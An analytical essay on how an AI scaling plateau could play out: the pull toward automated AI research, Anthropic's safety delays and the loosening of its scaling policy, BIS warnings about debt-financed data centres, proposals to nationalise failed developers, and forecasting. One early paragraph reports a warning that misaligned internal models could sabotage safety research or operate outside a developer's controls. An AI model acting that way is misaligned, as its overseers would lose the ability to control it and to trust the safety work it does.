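Automated research would probably tempt a struggling developer most, because the developer would already be paying for the chips. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving computing power from other work, whereas training that many people takes years. A developer whose larger training runs had stopped producing better models could assign the spare capacity to AI researchers and hope they found a better method in time to save the company.

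According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could undermine its research, introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models, or let models operate outside its controls. Those models also do some of Anthropic's safety research, so they could weaken the work meant to catch such problems.

The danger depends on the kind of plateau. If models have stopped improving, they may be too weak to make the breakthrough the developer hopes for, or to do much damage in trying. A plateau in returns is more worrying because models keep getting more capable while the developer runs out of money to test them properly.

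### Evidence on whether commercial pressure overrides caution

Anthropic has sometimes accepted a commercial cost for safety. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It was unsure whether the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic was then a small company with no long-term contracts to pay for.

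Anthropic later adopted a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and deployment measures as models reach set levels of risk. It loosened this policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it no longer promises to do so regardless of what rivals do. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe. This reasoning is similar to that of the two-firm example, in which a firm loses by holding back alone. The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but weaker evidence about the effects of financial distress, because Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly at the time.

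Many employees doubt that companies can slow down on their own. In July 2026, 1,224 staff of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In December the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

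That is only about 5% to 7% of six weeks, probably mostly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals don't have to wait. The AI Futures Project favours much longer delays, and in July it called for postponing superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's estimate also measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could still be valuable if it prevents someone from stealing the next model.

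Anthropic announced the delay ten days after it reported the proceeds of its share sale, so the delay shows that a developer with plenty of money will sometimes wait. The same six-week delay would cost a developer much more if it needed a new model to meet next year's payments.

### Losses in the financial system

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which supports central banks, grew more worried about AI borrowing during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided AI firms met high expectations for their earnings. By June, BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* was warning that disappointing returns could trigger a sudden loss of financing and a "protracted investment bust". In October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) found that companies were paying for a rising share of AI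 infrastructure with long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep borrowing off their balance sheets.

In March, the BIS described one such arrangement as "shadow borrowing". A hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a separate company, which borrows money to build a data centre. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the separate company uses the rent to repay its lenders. Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. Most of the debt does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

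Suppose the separate company borrows $9 billion and adds $1 billion from its shareholders to build a $10 billion data centre. A plateau then halves the value of the site, and the hyperscaler uses an exit clause to leave. The lenders can recover $5 billion, so they lose $4 billion and the shareholders lose everything. If the hyperscaler had guaranteed the debt, it would have to cover the lenders' $4 billion loss. BIS found that firms disclose the terms of these deals poorly, so outsiders often can't tell which company would take the loss. It also saw a risk that borrowers had pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

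The losses could spread beyond AI. Construction and engineering contractors, many of which have weak finances, would lose orders. Direct lending funds, the largest part of private credit, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, though the share that depends on AI alone must be smaller. Investors in some of these funds already want their money back. If the funds stopped lending, small and medium-sized companies with no connection to AI could lose their main source of credit. Banks and insurers have ties to the same funds, and BIS cannot clearly measure the banks' exposure.

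BIS compared the AI boom with the canal and railway manias, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom. Each began with a real technological advance, attracted more money than it could repay, and ended in a recession, but BIS picked only booms that failed. It also modelled AI as a contest in which firms spend to win market share. In this model, the industry's total profit shrinks as firms spend more, and can become a loss if AI turns out to be half as productive as expected and some lenders withdraw.

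Spending could also collapse without a plateau. In September, BIS's *Rising financing costs bite into markets* (2026) reported that renewed worries about inflation had raised borrowing costs, especially for lower-rated companies and some AI-linked borrowers. If lenders forced developers to cancel large training runs, progress might slow, and outsiders could easily mistake the slowdown for a limit on what larger models can do.

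### Nationalising a failed developer

If a leading developer failed, somebody would have to decide what happened to its models, staff and contracts. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes that the American government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail in the financial markets. Each company's research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and public bodies would run its computing separately, like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers' pay would move towards civil-service levels.

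Schneier and Sanders argue that a public owner could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public, whereas private developers build ever larger models partly to excite investors. They point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already operate public AI laboratories. A public owner would also have no shareholders who might be tempted by the gamble described above. Refusing to compensate investors is also important for discouraging that gamble, because lenders who expected a rescue would have less reason to restrain a risky developer.

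Some readers of the essay objected that they did not trust any government with these systems, and others thought private buyers would take over whatever was useful. One argued that many customers will soon run small models on their own computers, so the government would be rescuing data centres that few people need.

Some recent evidence supports the objection about trust. Nolan reports that in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A nationalised Anthropic could hardly refuse such a demand. A government that sees AI as a decisive military technology might also race harder than a private owner that has run out of money.

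The takeover would cost a lot unless a bankruptcy court first cancelled many of the contracts. Anthropic's computing commitments for the next 12 months alone equal about a third of the federal research portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. Civil-service pay could also drive away the staff who make the takeover worthwhile, including safety researchers, if private rivals were still hiring.

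### Cheap computing for new owners

Without a public takeover, creditors would sell or rent out the failed developer's computers for whatever they could get. After 2001, buyers of bankrupt fibre networks profited from similarly low prices. With AI, cheap capacity would also let more organisations afford to train a powerful model.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, nearly all of it for chips, and after a crash chips sell for a fifth of their original price. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, then two years later a buyer could repeat the run for:

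$1 billion / (5 × 9) = about $22 million

The true figure would be higher, because electricity and engineers would not become cheaper in the same way. Even so, companies, governments and perhaps criminal groups that could not have afforded the original run might be able to match its result. Some would test their models less carefully than the first developer did, and regulators would have more owners to watch. University safety researchers could also benefit, since they often cannot afford to study models of this size.

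Surplus chips could also make progress more abrupt. Normally, when researchers discover a better training method, developers often have to build more computers before they can use it at full scale. After a plateau, they would already have computers sitting partly idle. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that fundamentally new approaches will appear mostly in response to the limits of the current one, which is when this surplus would be largest. Capabilities might stay level for several years and then jump before safety testers had prepared. The risk would fade as the chips aged, unless owners kept replacing them.

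### Ways to find a limit earlier or at lower cost

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the staged investment that Epoch AI expects investors to prefer. A developer can build a project in full now for 100, or build 30% of it first and finish it only if the results are good. Waiting raises the cost of the remaining 70% by a fifth and loses 10 in revenue. The chance of a plateau is 40%.

| | Build everything now | Build in two stages |
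|---|---|---|
| Cost and revenue if scaling works | 100 and 200 | 114 and 190 |
| Cost and revenue after a plateau | 100 and 40 | 30 and 12 |
| Expected profit | 36 | 38.4 |
| Loss after a plateau | 60 | 18 |

Building in stages has a slightly higher expected profit and a much smaller possible loss. It also keeps debts low, so shareholders have less reason to gamble after a bad result. But if waiting reduced revenue by more than 14, building everything at once would have the higher expected profit. A developer facing strong competition may therefore not choose to build in stages. Lenders could require it by releasing each part of a loan only after seeing results from the previous part.

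Those results need to be hard for the developer to reinterpret afterwards. Before a large run, the developer could give an independent auditor its forecasts of the pretraining loss and of scores on private tests, then report the actual figures when the run ended. This would cost very little compared with the run. Sharing the figures confidentially with lenders and regulators would protect the developer's secrets better than publishing them, but the public would have to rely on the judgment of those lenders and regulators.

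When figures are published is just as important. Investors deciding in 2024 whether to pay for larger clusters could have used the loss figures that OpenAI published only in November 2026.

*From AGI to ASI* proposes a broader system of forecasts. Researchers would track quantities such as the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and AI's effect on productivity in particular industries. They would build several models of how these quantities affect one another and use them to identify thresholds that distinguish one future from another. For example, forecasters might agree in advance to take a return plateau seriously if computing costs grew 2.5-fold in a year while revenue grew only 1.5-fold. The paper suggests creating permanent forecasting organisations to keep the estimates up to date.

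Forecasts need frequent updates because small uncertainties compound. Bengio and colleagues report that better methods may cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Combined with the other growth rates above, that range means effective compute would grow between about 420-fold and 11,400-fold in three years, a 27-fold difference. A forecast made when a developer signs a contract may therefore be of little use by the time the data centre opens.

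Such forecasts are most useful for warning of shortages of power, chips, data or money, and much less useful for anticipating new methods, such as the reasoning models of 2024. *From AGI to ASI* describes true paradigm shifts as almost impossible to predict.
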